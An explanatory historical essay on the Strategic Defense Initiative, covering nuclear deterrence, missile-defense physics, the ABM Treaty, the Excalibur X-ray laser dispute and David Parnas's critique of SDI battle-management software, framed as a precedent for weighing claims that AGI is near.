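# The Strategic Defense Initiative as a Precedent for Doubting AGI Claims

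## Missile defense, deterrence and the argument from precedent

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars, was a United States research program on defenses against nuclear missiles. President Ronald Reagan called for it in March 1983. The government had not deployed the shield he described by 1993, when it renamed the program. SDI's history now serves as a precedent for thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Authors differ on the exact threshold, such as whether to compare the system with an ordinary person or an expert. There are two inferences from SDI to AGI, and judging either one requires some knowledge of nuclear strategy and of how a missile flies.

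### Deterrence by retaliation

During the Cold War neither superpower could stop the other's missiles, so each relied on the threat to strike back. A country has no reason to launch a surprise attack if enough of its opponent's weapons would survive to devastate it in return. Strategists call this deterrence by retaliation. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by physicists and engineers, reports that each side deployed more than 10,000 strategic nuclear warheads. The United States spread its warheads among submarines, bombers and land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), partly because an attack timed to catch one of these forces would give warning to another. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a report by Congress's technical advisory office, judged the arrangement fairly stable.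 Either side could absorb a full first strike and still inflict devastating damage, so a leader in a crisis could wait.

A missile defense may undermine deterrence by giving both sides a reason to strike first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals have 1,000 warheads each and one builds a defense that can stop 150. The defense hardly matters against a full attack, since 850 warheads get through. But if the defended side strikes first and destroys 800 of the rival's warheads on the ground, the rival can fire back only 200, of which 50 get through. Knowing this, the rival may decide to fire before it loses the chance. President Richard Nixon acknowledged the problem in 1969, when he said that a heavy defense of American cities "might look to an opponent like the prelude to an offensive strategy".

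The danger depends on what the defense protects. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that defending only missile silos should make a crisis less dangerous, because it preserves the power to retaliate, while defending only cities should make one more dangerous. It worried most about a case in which both sides could protect either their silos or their cities but not both. Each country might then be able to survive, but only by striking first. The Office declined to give an overall verdict on defenses because the answer depended on too many combinations of forces and on what each government believed about the other's forces.

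A missile defense gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, because even one warhead on one city is a catastrophe, but rivals respond to the defense from the start. The American Physical Society attributes this early response to the slowness of weapons programs. A major weapon takes a decade or more to field and should then stay useful for at least another decade, so planners have to guess at the other side's forces 20 years ahead, and they tend to assume the worst. Their guesses can include a defense that does not yet work and perhaps never will.

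### How a missile flies, and where a defense can stop it

In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, the physicist Ashton Carter (1984) traced the flight of a hypothetical Soviet ICBM with the engines of the American MX missile. The first stage burns for 55 seconds and lifts the missile to 22 kilometers. The second burns for another 55 seconds, up to 82 kilometers, and the third for 60 seconds, up to about 200. This boost phase takes about three minutes. A small vehicle called a bus then carries ten warheads onward. For roughly the next 500 seconds, the bus adjusts its course slightly before releasing each warhead, so that they fly toward different targets. It can also release decoys.

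After the engines stop, everything coasts through space in the midcourse phase, which lasts 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. (Some authors count the work of the bus as a separate, post-boost phase.) The terminal phase begins when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) puts it at about 30 seconds.

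The boost phase is the most attractive time to attack a missile. A burning rocket gives off heat that sensors can easily detect and decoys can hardly imitate. Boosters are also more fragile than warheads, which have to survive re-entry. Most importantly, destroying one booster removes every warhead and decoy on board, while each missile that escapes may release hundreds of objects that the later layers of the defense have to track and sort.

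The difficulty is lack of time. In the American Physical Society's model of a solid-fuel North Korean missile, an interceptor has to arrive within 145 seconds of launch to protect the whole continental United States. Sensors need about 45 of those seconds to determine where the missile is going. In the remaining 100 seconds, an interceptor moving at 5 kilometers per second covers at most 500 kilometers, and less in practice because it has to accelerate first. This assumes the defense fires almost automatically. Allowing 30 seconds for a human decision would shorten the reach by about another 135 kilometers.

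Soviet missile fields were spread over a large region, much farther than that from any ship or friendly base, so boost-phase defenses against them were planned for orbit. But satellites circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them are out of range of a given launch. The Society calculates that a defense would need at least 1,600 orbiting interceptors to have a chance against one of these solid-fuel missiles, and about 16,000 against ten launched together.

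An attacker can leave the defense even less time by building rockets that burn faster. The large Soviet SS-18 burned for five minutes and the MX for three, but neither side had designed its rockets with a boost-phase defense in mind. Carter reported on studies for the Defense Department of a booster about the size of the MX that would finish burning in under a minute, at an altitude of 80 to 90 kilometers, where the air still blocks some kinds of beam weapon. The faster burn would reduce the payload by a quarter.

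In the midcourse phase, the defender has far more time but also has to deal with decoys. There is no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, so a metal-coated balloon travels alongside a warhead throughout this phase. The attacker can also hide the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like the decoys, or break up the spent rocket stage to add debris. A defender who cannot tell the objects apart has to shoot at all of them and may run out of interceptors. Air resistance strips away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. An interceptor that waits until then must be based near the target, so a terminal defense can protect a city or a base but not a country.

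The attacker chooses most of these conditions after seeing what the defender has built. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that this made missile defense different from the great technical projects its advocates invoked, because the Moon and the atomic nucleus "did not hide, run away, or shoot back". It also warned against judging a new defense as though the competition would stop on the day it entered service.

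### From Nike Zeus to Safeguard

The United States had been through one full cycle of missile defense before SDI. That cycle began in the late 1950s with Nike Zeus, an Army system of nuclear-armed interceptors. In 1961 Richard Morse, the Army's director of research and development, told a House committee that there was no single facet of Zeus that "any competent technical person that I know questions". The testimony appears in Herbert Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026), an article on why American planners so often expect too much of new weapons in the short run. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, cancelled Zeus. Its radars could not tell warheads from decoys, and each could track only one target at a time.

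Its successor, Nike-X, paired a long-range interceptor called Spartan with a very fast short-range one called Sprint. The system's phased-array radars steered their beams electronically and could follow hundreds of objects. Sprint was to launch only after the atmosphere had exposed the decoys, then destroy the warhead in the few seconds that remained. In 1966 Secretary of the Army Stanley Resor assured Congress that "all major engineering problems have been solved" and that he foresaw only minor fixes to the design.

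Lin overstates the case in writing that technical feasibility was not in doubt at the time. McNamara resisted deploying Nike-X throughout, and analysts had found that the Soviet Union could defeat such a system with more missiles, or even crude decoys, for less than the system would cost to build. Resor may still have been right about the engineering. The Office of Technology Assessment later recalled that by the end of the decade people understood the costs and capabilities of these systems reasonably well, and most also agreed that the likely Soviet countermeasures would make them much less effective. The Army's assurances were therefore about the hardware and did not account for the Soviet response. The Army also wanted to build the system, and there were informed doubters in the same government.

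Pressure to deploy something kept growing, partly because of reports that the Soviet Union was building a defense around Moscow. In a September 1967 speech, McNamara set out his case against missile defense and then announced Sentinel, a thin nationwide system against the small missile force that China might acquire. Its supporters expected complaints from cities left off the first list of sites, but the complaints came from people who lived near the chosen sites. Nixon replaced Sentinel in March 1969 with Safeguard, which used similar equipment mainly to protect missile silos. A Senate attempt to delay Safeguard failed in a 50–50 tie. The Army opened a single Safeguard site, in North Dakota, in 1975. The government shut it down within months because it concluded that the site gave too little protection to justify the cost.

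### The 1972 treaty

By then the two superpowers had agreed to leave themselves largely undefended against ballistic missiles. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. Article I of the treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces with a summary in *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, banned defending the national territory or laying the groundwork for such a defense. Article III allowed each side two exceptions, one site around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not form a regional shield. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each, and the Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow while the United States kept the one in North Dakota.

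Article V had the largest consequences for SDI. It prohibited developing, testing or deploying defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Laboratory research stayed legal, but a country that wanted to test a laser or an interceptor in orbit as a missile defense would eventually have to amend the treaty, reinterpret it or leave. Article XV let either party leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. The United States gave notice on December 13, 2001 and withdrew on June 13, 2002, according to the reference page *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

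It is hard to say whether the treaty restrained anyone. It rested on the idea that a country facing no defenses needs fewer missiles to be sure of getting through. Yet the Office of Technology Assessment struggled to name any offensive weapon that the arms agreements of the 1970s had stopped, and the United States more than doubled its deliverable strategic warheads in the early and mid-1970s. Supporters of the treaty replied that both sides might have built even more if they had faced defenses. Critics argued that Moscow had used the treaty to slow American work on defenses while building missiles accurate enough to threaten American silos. These critics were an important part of the audience for Reagan's proposal.

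### Two inferences about AGI

Officials were already using arguments from precedent to defend SDI. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger recalled that in 1932 Albert Einstein had seen no sign that anyone would ever obtain nuclear energy. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, cited Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off. Both men were arguing that since experts had been so wrong before, the critics of missile defense could be wrong too.

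The Office of Technology Assessment answered that Einstein had been correct on the evidence of 1932, because nobody had yet discovered the fission of heavy elements. It also cited predictions that had proved too optimistic. In 1955 David Sarnoff, the chairman of the electronics company RCA, took it for granted that ships, aircraft and even cars would run on atomic fuel before 1980, and a year later the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that energy might be free within a few decades. Anyone can find a precedent for belief or disbelief, so a precedent is persuasive only if the new case resembles the old one in whatever caused the old outcome.

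The first inference from SDI to AGI concerns whether to believe a forecast:

1. Officials and some scientists promised a defense that would make nuclear missiles useless.
2. The program missed its dates, changed its design repeatedly and never deployed that defense.
3. Claims that AGI is near resemble those promises in the respects that matter.
4. Officials should therefore discount claims that AGI is near.

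The argument depends mostly on step 3, which needs its own justification. Even Lin, who treats missile defense as a leading example of misplaced optimism, leaves AI off the list of comparable weapons and discusses it separately as a qualitatively different technology.

The second inference concerns what a forecast does to other people, whether or not it is true:

1. SDI never delivered the shield.
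2. The prospect of it nevertheless put pressure on Moscow and changed Soviet spending, forces, negotiating positions or policy.
3. An oversold program can therefore have strategic effects without a working technology.
4. Exaggerated claims about AGI could in the same way change what a rival state does.

Step 2 is the weak point here. Because nuclear planners look 20 years ahead and assume the worst, there is reason to expect such an effect, but whether SDI had one depends on what Soviet leaders decided. The two inferences are also independent. An official who thinks AGI is decades away still has to ask what a rival government will do if it believes AGI is closer.

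## 1983 to 1986: what was promised, and by whom

Between 1983 and 1986, officials promised three different things under the name of SDI:

1. A population shield, meaning a defense so good that Americans would no longer have to rely on the threat of retaliation.
2. A partial defense, which would let some warheads through but leave Soviet planners so unsure of the result that an attack would not be worth launching. This would strengthen deterrence rather than replace it.
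3. Research, which would tell a later president and Congress whether to build anything.

Each of these promises would be broken by a different outcome. The shield would have failed if even a few dozen warheads hit cities. A partial defense could let hundreds through and still serve its purpose, and a research program could succeed even if researchers concluded that missile defense would not work. Whether SDI overpromised therefore depends on which promise a speaker was making, which is often hard to tell because the same people made more than one, sometimes in the same document.

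### Reagan's speech

On March 23, 1983, Reagan asked his television audience to imagine that the United States could "intercept and destroy strategic ballistic missiles before they reached our own soil" (*Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*). He called on the scientists who had created nuclear weapons to find a way to make those weapons "impotent and obsolete". This population shield is the part of the speech that people remember.

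Reagan was more careful about dates than his reputation suggests. He called the task formidable and said it "may not be accomplished before the end of this century". He expected years and "probably decades" of work, with failures along the way. He acknowledged that a country with both defenses and offensive missiles could look aggressive. That night he ordered only an effort to define a long-term research program, within the limits of the ABM Treaty.

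Reagan hedged much more about when the defense would arrive than about whether it would. "I believe we can do it," he said near the end of his speech. In the passage on missile defense, he did not mention that the Soviet Union might redesign its missiles to get past an American defense, although American analysts had raised that objection to Nike-X in the 1960s. He set no deadline, but he was more confident of the eventual result than the evidence in 1983 justified.

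Few of the government's technical advisers had expected the proposal. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, learned of it only a few weeks before the broadcast. Victor Reis, who worked for Keyworth, compared the draft to laetrile, a quack cancer remedy, and soon resigned. Reagan wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for the day of the broadcast that he and his staff had worked on the speech for about 72 hours, right up to the deadline. Missile defense took up a small part of it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), 80 percent of the text was about the need to rearm against the Soviet Union.

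### Two expert panels

Two weeks later, the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), chaired by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, gave Reagan a much less optimistic assessment of missile defense. Reagan had asked the commission in January to study the future of American ICBMs, and it had consulted more than 200 technical experts. The commission found that current technology offered "no real promise" of defending the country against a massive attack in the twentieth century. It thought defending missile silos would be easier, though still difficult against an attacker who could aim many warheads at each silo. It also saw no defensive technology that was practical, survivable, cheap and effective enough to take beyond the development stage.

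The commission still wanted vigorous research on missile defense, but its reasons differed from Reagan's. It wanted to protect the United States from a Soviet technical surprise and to reduce Moscow's incentive to abandon the ABM Treaty. On April 19 Reagan endorsed the commission's recommendations in a statement (Reagan Library, 1983). In it, he described his own program as research to "reduce, someday," the threat from missiles, although in March he had spoken of eliminating it.

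The commission had judged only what current technology could do. Reagan's supporters could reply that SDI was about new technology, and he ordered a study of what new technology could do. James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, led more than 50 scientists and engineers, most of whom worked for the weapons laboratories, defense contractors or the Pentagon. Those jobs gave them relevant knowledge and a stake in the answer. The Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984) is the public summary of their work.

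The Fletcher team concluded that "powerful new technologies" justified a major development effort, but that nobody could make an informed decision about developing a system before the end of the 1980s. It said the hardest problems would probably take ten to twenty years of research. These included stopping missiles in the boost phase, sorting warheads from decoys, protecting satellites from attack and writing the software. The team thought the country might deploy parts of a defense between 1990 and 2000, and that an effective one could follow in the next century. Gerold Yonas, who led the panel on beam weapons, recalls in the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that the team proposed a five-year, $25 billion research plan as the basis for a decision on deployment.

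The team's optimistic tone was hard to reconcile with its timetable. It wrote that new sensors and projectiles "appear to eliminate the difficulties of midcourse intercept", but a few pages later it listed sorting warheads from decoys in midcourse among the problems that needed ten to twenty years of research.

The arithmetic behind the shield was optimistic too. The team pointed out that if a defense has three layers and each lets through 10 percent of what reaches it, only 0.1 percent gets through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). The largest attack the team considered had more than 30,000 warheads, so about 30 would still arrive. This also assumes that each layer works equally well however the others perform. The Department of Defense summary gives reason to doubt that, because every missile that escapes the first layer adds to the work of the later ones. If the boost-phase layer stopped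 half the missiles instead of 90 percent, the later layers would face five times as many objects. Even if each of them still stopped 90 percent, which is unlikely, about 150 warheads would arrive.

The scope had also narrowed. Reagan had spoken of making nuclear weapons obsolete, but the preface to the summary applied his phrase to the ballistic missile threat, and the study left out bombers and cruise missiles. A perfect SDI would not have stopped the 150 or so Soviet heavy bombers that the Scowcroft commission counted.

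In a letter introducing the summary, Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, found "great promise for achieving the President's goal" and predicted that American ingenuity would make the vision a reality. But on another occasion he said that beam weapons were at least two decades away and that the cost of developing them would be "staggering".

### From shield to deterrence to research

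Once the program had an office and a budget, officials described it modestly. From 1984 they called SDI long-term research into whether defenses were feasible, with a deployment decision possible in the early to mid-1990s, according to *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, a report by Congress's policy analysts at the Congressional Research Service. The formal goals were more ambitious. SDI would provide options to eliminate the missile threat and thereby support "a better basis for deterring aggression" (Congressional Research Service, 1987). A reader could take this as a promise of either the shield or a partial defense. The White House summary, *President's Strategic Defense Initiative*, described technologies with "potential for strengthening deterrence".

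A companion study to Fletcher's, led by the strategist Fred Hoffman, argued that partial systems might be feasible sooner than a nearly leakproof one. Nearly five years after the speech, when the study *Future SDI (Strategic Defense Initiative) decision making* was written, some observers were complaining that the main goal had shifted from protecting the population to strengthening deterrence.

Officials also reported progress on components, which is easy to mistake for progress on a defense. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson ran the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office in charge of the program. In October 1985 he told senators that the potential for large, effective ground-based lasers was "very real", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Budget Limits ‘Star Wars,’ Pentagon Says*. He added that work on the rail gun, which fires projectiles with magnetic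 force, was well ahead of schedule. Both statements could be true even if no one had made progress on the boost-phase and decoy problems since the Fletcher team's work.

It is a problem to justify funding with the promise of a shield and then answer critics of the shield by saying that SDI is only research, because no evidence could then count against the program. Setting a distant goal, paying for research and settling for a partial result is fine in principle, and giving up a goal can be an honest response to evidence.

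Paul Nitze, Reagan's most experienced arms-control adviser, proposed tests that a defense could fail. In a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985, he set two conditions for deploying one. It had to be survivable, because otherwise, as Time quoted him, "the defenses would themselves be tempting targets". It also had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding to the defense must cost less than the extra missiles or countermeasures needed to defeat the addition. *No Retirement, 1989–2004*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, calls these the Nitze criteria.

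The cost test compares what each side would have to spend after the first defenses are deployed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union can add 100 warheads for $1 billion. If stopping them costs the United States $3 billion, the Soviet Union can keep building and the defense will fall further behind. If stopping them costs $500 million, the extra warheads are a waste of money and the Soviet Union has a reason to negotiate. The Fletcher team had already set a design goal that midcourse interceptors should cost less than the warheads they destroy, and Nitze made that goal a condition for deployment.

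A defense could pass both tests without being close to leakproof, so Nitze had in effect set terms for the partial defense. His speech was part of what the State Department's *Editorial Note* calls a "strategic concept", which was to begin with ten years of radical cuts in offensive weapons. According to *The Strategic Concept*, an earlier chapter of the same biography, aides to Defense Secretary Weinberger and members of the National Security Council staff suspected that Nitze wanted to trade SDI away for a treaty. In the chapter's reading, he did want a deal, but as a way to link Reagan's vision to a more achievable transition from offensive to defensive weapons.

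### The bomb-pumped laser

The boldest technical claims of these years were about Excalibur, a laser powered by a nuclear bomb. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, was working on it.

To make a laser, you pump energy into a material until enough of its atoms are in an excited state. Light of the right wavelength then triggers the atoms to release their energy as more light of the same wavelength, traveling in the same direction, so the beam grows. X-rays are very hard to produce this way because the excited states hold far more energy than those in an ordinary laser and last for a much shorter time, so the pump has to deliver enormous power almost instantly.

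A nuclear explosion can power an X-ray laser because it releases much of its energy as X-rays. Livermore's designers planned to surround a bomb with thin metal rods. The bomb's X-rays would turn each rod into a hot gas of charged atoms, which would emit X-rays of their own. Those traveling along the rod's length would pass the largest number of excited atoms and become the strongest, so a narrow beam would leave the end of the rod just before the explosion destroyed it. Since each rod could point at a different missile, one bomb might stop dozens of them.

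The weapon had to work in space, because air absorbs X-rays. Daniel Graham, a retired general who favored small interceptors, pointed out that a single Soviet missile could destroy an Excalibur station in orbit. The station could not shoot back without blowing itself up. Edward Teller, the physicist who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb and to found Livermore, answered that submarines could launch the lasers once an attack had begun. The launch would use up part of an already short boost phase.

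Livermore tested the idea in underground nuclear explosions in Nevada. The instruments failed in the first attempt, in 1978. A test in November 1980 gave the first good sign of a working laser, and another on December 16, 1983 seemed to confirm it. The scientists were trying to measure the beam's total power, wavelength and spread, as well as when it switched on and for how long, according to *SDI Program* (1986), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Power and spread together determine the beam's brightness, which is what matters for a weapon. At the same power, a beam that spreads half as much in each direction is four times as bright.

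The power measurements turned out to be unreliable. The scientists inferred the strength of the beam from how brightly a set of beryllium reflectors shone. George Maenchen, a Livermore scientist, warned that heat from the explosion could make the reflectors glow on their own. Scientists at Los Alamos, the country's other main weapons-design laboratory, later found that oxygen in the reflectors did produce a false signal. In November 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported that the instrument had a "design flaw" and that classified reviews had cast doubt on earlier claims for the weapon.

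GAO disagreed with part of this account. It found inaccuracies in the power calculations but no design flaw "as such", and said it could not explain why in an unclassified document. It interviewed the reviewers and critics the newspaper had named, and none questioned that the laser had worked as a laser. Some Los Alamos scientists were more skeptical after their own test in August 1984 suggested little or no laser action. But even if GAO was right, brightness mattered more, because a real X-ray laser can still be far too weak to destroy a missile. In December 1985 Livermore ran a test with hydrogen in place of the beryllium, and the output was at most a tenth of what theory predicted.

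### Teller's letters and Woodruff's objections

By then, Teller had been writing to senior officials for two years. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) reconstructs the correspondence but omits the secret dates and numbers. On December 22, 1983, six days after the apparently successful test, Teller told Keyworth that three measured factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the X-ray laser was ready for engineering.

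Roy Woodruff, the Livermore associate director who oversaw the work, drafted a correction. He wanted to say "solid qualitative agreement", which would imply a weaker grasp of the physics, and to add that the laser was not ready for engineering and had no established military use. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send it. Batzel later explained that Keyworth was a physicist who knew the program and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". Teller argued in his defense that, to a theorist, the basic question was whether an X-ray laser could exist at all, and that once the test had settled that, the rest was engineering.

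Teller went further a year later. On December 28, 1984, he wrote to Nitze and to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about Super-Excalibur, a far brighter design that had not undergone a nuclear test. He told Nitze that one laser module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles rose within its field of view.

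Woodruff drafted another correction, and again Batzel preferred that he not send it. Woodruff estimated that even the original Excalibur brightness was out of reach in the twentieth century at current funding. He thought about $150 million a year might achieve it sooner, but a complete weapon would then take more years and several billion dollars. He called a weapon like the one Teller had described "not impossible, but very unlikely". Batzel said he had no problem with these technical comments but objected to a laboratory official asking Nitze for money outside the normal budget process.

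Woodruff briefed Nitze in person for two hours on February 7, 1985, but left no document behind. Nitze, unlike McFarlane, had heard both sides when he set out his criteria in Philadelphia thirteen days later. In April, Lowell Wood, Teller's protégé at Livermore, briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA. Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey afterward.

Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985. In April 1987 he filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory. He accused Teller and Wood of making "overly optimistic, technically incorrect statements" to the nation's highest policymakers, and Batzel of refusing to pass on corrections. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported the accusations when the grievance became public that October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*,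 Woodruff said he had been forced out and reduced to entry-level status. The university promised him a suitable job.

The dispute led to the 1988 review, which helped Teller's side more than Woodruff's. GAO found that Livermore's official presentations, including some of Woodruff's own, contained claims similar to most of those he objected to. In January 1984, for instance, Woodruff had sent Keyworth and others a memorandum describing two of the three disputed factors as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". Wood's briefing to Casey relied on test results that the laboratory believed at the time and corrected only that summer. Teller's letters also included qualifiers, such as "considerable luck". Two physicists who investigated for the Department of Energy, John Foster and George Dacey, concluded that Teller and Wood were optimistic but had presented their views as their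 own. The officials Foster asked said they had not been misled.

This finding is a weaker defense than it appears, because GAO used Livermore's official statements as its standard of comparison and did not try to determine whether either side was correct. Those statements were not fully independent either, since the laboratory's managers began to mention the Super-Excalibur brightness goal in their presentations shortly after Teller's letters. GAO did not check the official files for anything like the executive-desk claim, the most extravagant of all. Batzel told a House committee in February 1986 that no data supported that claim, though he later added that no data refuted it. Most of the Livermore scientists who gave GAO an opinion thought that reaching Super-Excalibur's brightness within a few years was conceivable or "not impossible". Woodruff had used the same words in the letter he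 never sent, but had added "very unlikely".

Representative Pete Stark called the review "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and asked GAO to retract it. GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

By then Excalibur was nearly over. A test in April 1987 showed that an earlier success in focusing the beam had been an illusion. That year a panel of physicists judged that many of the laser's basic concepts still had to be validated. The government stopped developing it as a weapon in 1988 and canceled the last planned test in 1992.

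### What officials could know

Casey or McFarlane could hardly have checked what they heard. Livermore designed the laser, built the instruments, interpreted the results and competed for the money that good results would bring. The critics quoted in the press were, as GAO put it, "program participants or peer reviewers" rather than outsiders, and according to the Department of Energy, Livermore had requested most of the scientific reviews. These reviews found the measurement problem, so the system worked to some extent. GAO reports that the laboratory gave SDIO the results at a briefing in June 1985 and returned in July with revised data, but unnamed officials told the press that Livermore had used its old charts in July. Outsiders could not settle this because the data were secret.

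Secrecy also shaped the argument for more money. The Department of Energy argued that the only way to judge what a Soviet X-ray laser might do was to do the same research at home. A bad test result could not refute this argument, because Soviet designers might have done better. The worry was reasonable, since such a laser would seriously threaten American satellites. But that threat also made Excalibur a reason to doubt the space-based shield it was supposed to be part of.

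According to press reports, Teller said at a September 1985 meeting with Abrahamson that Reagan had agreed to another $100 million for the project. GAO's figures fit this account. In fiscal year 1986, SDIO gave the weapons laboratories $38 million, including $20 million for Livermore's X-ray laser, and the Pentagon proposed to transfer another $62 million, mostly to Livermore.

Scientists who disagreed had few safe ways to say so. After Woodruff's complaint became public, Energy Secretary John Herrington warned weapons scientists against airing their disagreements in public and said the affair had "gotten totally out of proportion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. Woodruff answered that giving technical assessments was part of his job. Dacey, who investigated for the Department of Energy, had found that Batzel had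 the authority to ask Woodruff not to put his objections in writing. Dacey conceded, GAO reports, that the record would have been more complete if Woodruff's views had been better documented.

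## 1985 to 1988: the dispute over software and machine intelligence

A missile defense would be useless without battle management software, which tracks targets, assigns weapons to them and checks whether they were destroyed. In June 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist who was advising SDIO on this software, resigned because he thought nobody could make it trustworthy. The dispute was about how anyone could know that a defense worked if its first real use would be in a nuclear war. Outsiders could follow this argument, whereas the one over the X-ray laser had depended on secret measurements.

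### What the software had to do

The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study that Congress ordered, describes what the software would do in a hypothetical battle. Satellites detect the hot exhaust of rising missiles. For each missile, the computers open a track file that records its motion and predicts its next position. If two satellites see the same missile, the computers have to recognize that it is one object. They then choose a target, assign an interceptor, correct its course in flight and decide whether it hit. When a missile releases its warheads and decoys, one track becomes many. The satellites have to pass the files to one another and finally to the radars on the ground.

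A missile defense has to predict a warhead's path because the warhead travels far before a weapon can hit it. An interceptor flying at 8 kilometers per second needs 250 seconds to cover 2,000 kilometers, and in that time a warhead moves about 1,750 kilometers. A laser beam would arrive almost at once, but the sensors and computers might take 5 to 10 seconds to turn an observation into an order to fire, and the target could move as much as 70 kilometers while they do.

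The system might have to fire hundreds or thousands of interceptors within minutes of the first sign of a missile launch, so no operator could approve each shot. A commander could put the system on alert, authorize it to fire, switch to a backup program or choose among prepared tactics for the terminal phase, but the Office expected nearly everything else to be automatic.

Engineers could test a sensor or an interceptor by itself, but they could not stage a mass launch of Soviet missiles, with real Soviet decoys, nuclear explosions in space and attacks on the defense's own satellites. They could simulate such a battle only by guessing what the Soviet Union would do. People normally check a simulation by comparing its predictions with real events, but checking this one would have required a war.

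### Parnas's argument

Parnas had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft. The New York Times (1985) reported that he was still a consultant to the Navy and had no "objections to weapons development in general". He sent SDIO eight short essays with his resignation. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins by distinguishing software from older kinds of engineering.

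A bridge responds smoothly to its load, so if it holds 10 tons and 20 tons, an engineer can be confident that it holds 15. A program jumps between separate states, so it can work for two inputs and fail for one in between. Programmers also can't test every state. A program that depends on 50 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, and a computer that checked a million every second would need almost 36 years to check them all. Programmers therefore make software reliable mainly by using it, finding the errors and fixing them.

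Parnas argued that SDI's software could not go through this process:

1. Software that aims weapons has to contain assumptions about the targets. The Soviet Union could hide the characteristics of its missiles and decoys, and change some of them on the day of battle.
2. An attack would destroy some of the defense's computers, sensors and communication links, and nobody could predict which. Programs had coped well with such losses only when failures were rare, independent and of a familiar kind, and when the system had spare capacity and could afford to miss a deadline.
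3. The software would have to meet strict deadlines, but nobody could work out the heaviest load in advance.
4. It would be larger than any earlier program, and different teams would keep changing its parts.
5. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions before it was needed.
6. The war would be over before anyone could correct an error. The armed forces were used to making such corrections in the field, and the Navy even flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter.
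7. The country would therefore "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

Under this conclusion, the software might still work, but nobody would have good grounds for relying on it. Reagan's plan to shield the population required the country to rely on it completely.

Parnas then considered what might rescue the project, and of the possible remedies he had the most direct experience with better programming methods. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to show what the best academic methods could do by rebuilding one of the Navy's programs. They expected the work to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. The methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and they depended on experience with similar systems, which nobody had for SDI.

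Parnas expected little from artificial intelligence. Some people used the term for any program that solved a problem that had previously required human intelligence. He had seen outstanding work of this kind, but each program depended on a close study of its own problem, and he could find no common technique to apply to missile defense. Others meant programs that researchers built from experts' rules of thumb, adding a rule whenever the program could not handle a case. Parnas thought the results were hard to understand and that "one never knows when the program will fail". He also doubted that there were any experts to ask, because he knew of no one who could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

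In automatic programming, a computer writes a program from a description of what the program should do. Parnas pointed out that people had used the term since the 1940s for each new and more convenient programming language. If the description lists the steps to follow, writing it is already programming. If it gives only the desired result, he expected the computer to produce a program too inefficient for a battle. People also make mistakes in such descriptions, and nobody knew enough about a future attack to write a description that SDIO could trust.

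Program verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what it should do. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and he thought long proofs were unreliable if only their authors read them. He knew of just one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on very unrealistic assumptions. Even a flawless proof would not have satisfied him, because the specification could rest on wrong assumptions about the enemy.

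*Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft reply from that July apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objected that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. This is correct, and it is a fair answer to anyone who treated the 500-line limit as permanent, but it does not solve the problem of the missing specification.

Parnas concluded that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and he did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

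### The Eastport panel's reply

Parnas also wrote that no one on the panel he was leaving had built battle-management software and that all its members stood to profit if the program continued. The panel, called the Eastport Study Group, published its findings in December. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that suitable software could be built with technology that could exist "within the next several years", provided that SDIO designed the whole defense to make the software easier to build.

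Like Parnas, the panel expected the software to contain errors, accepted that no full-scale test was possible short of war, and did not expect artificial intelligence, automatic programming or verification to be enough. But Parnas had assumed that the defense would need coordination on a huge scale, and the panel thought SDIO could avoid most of that coordination.

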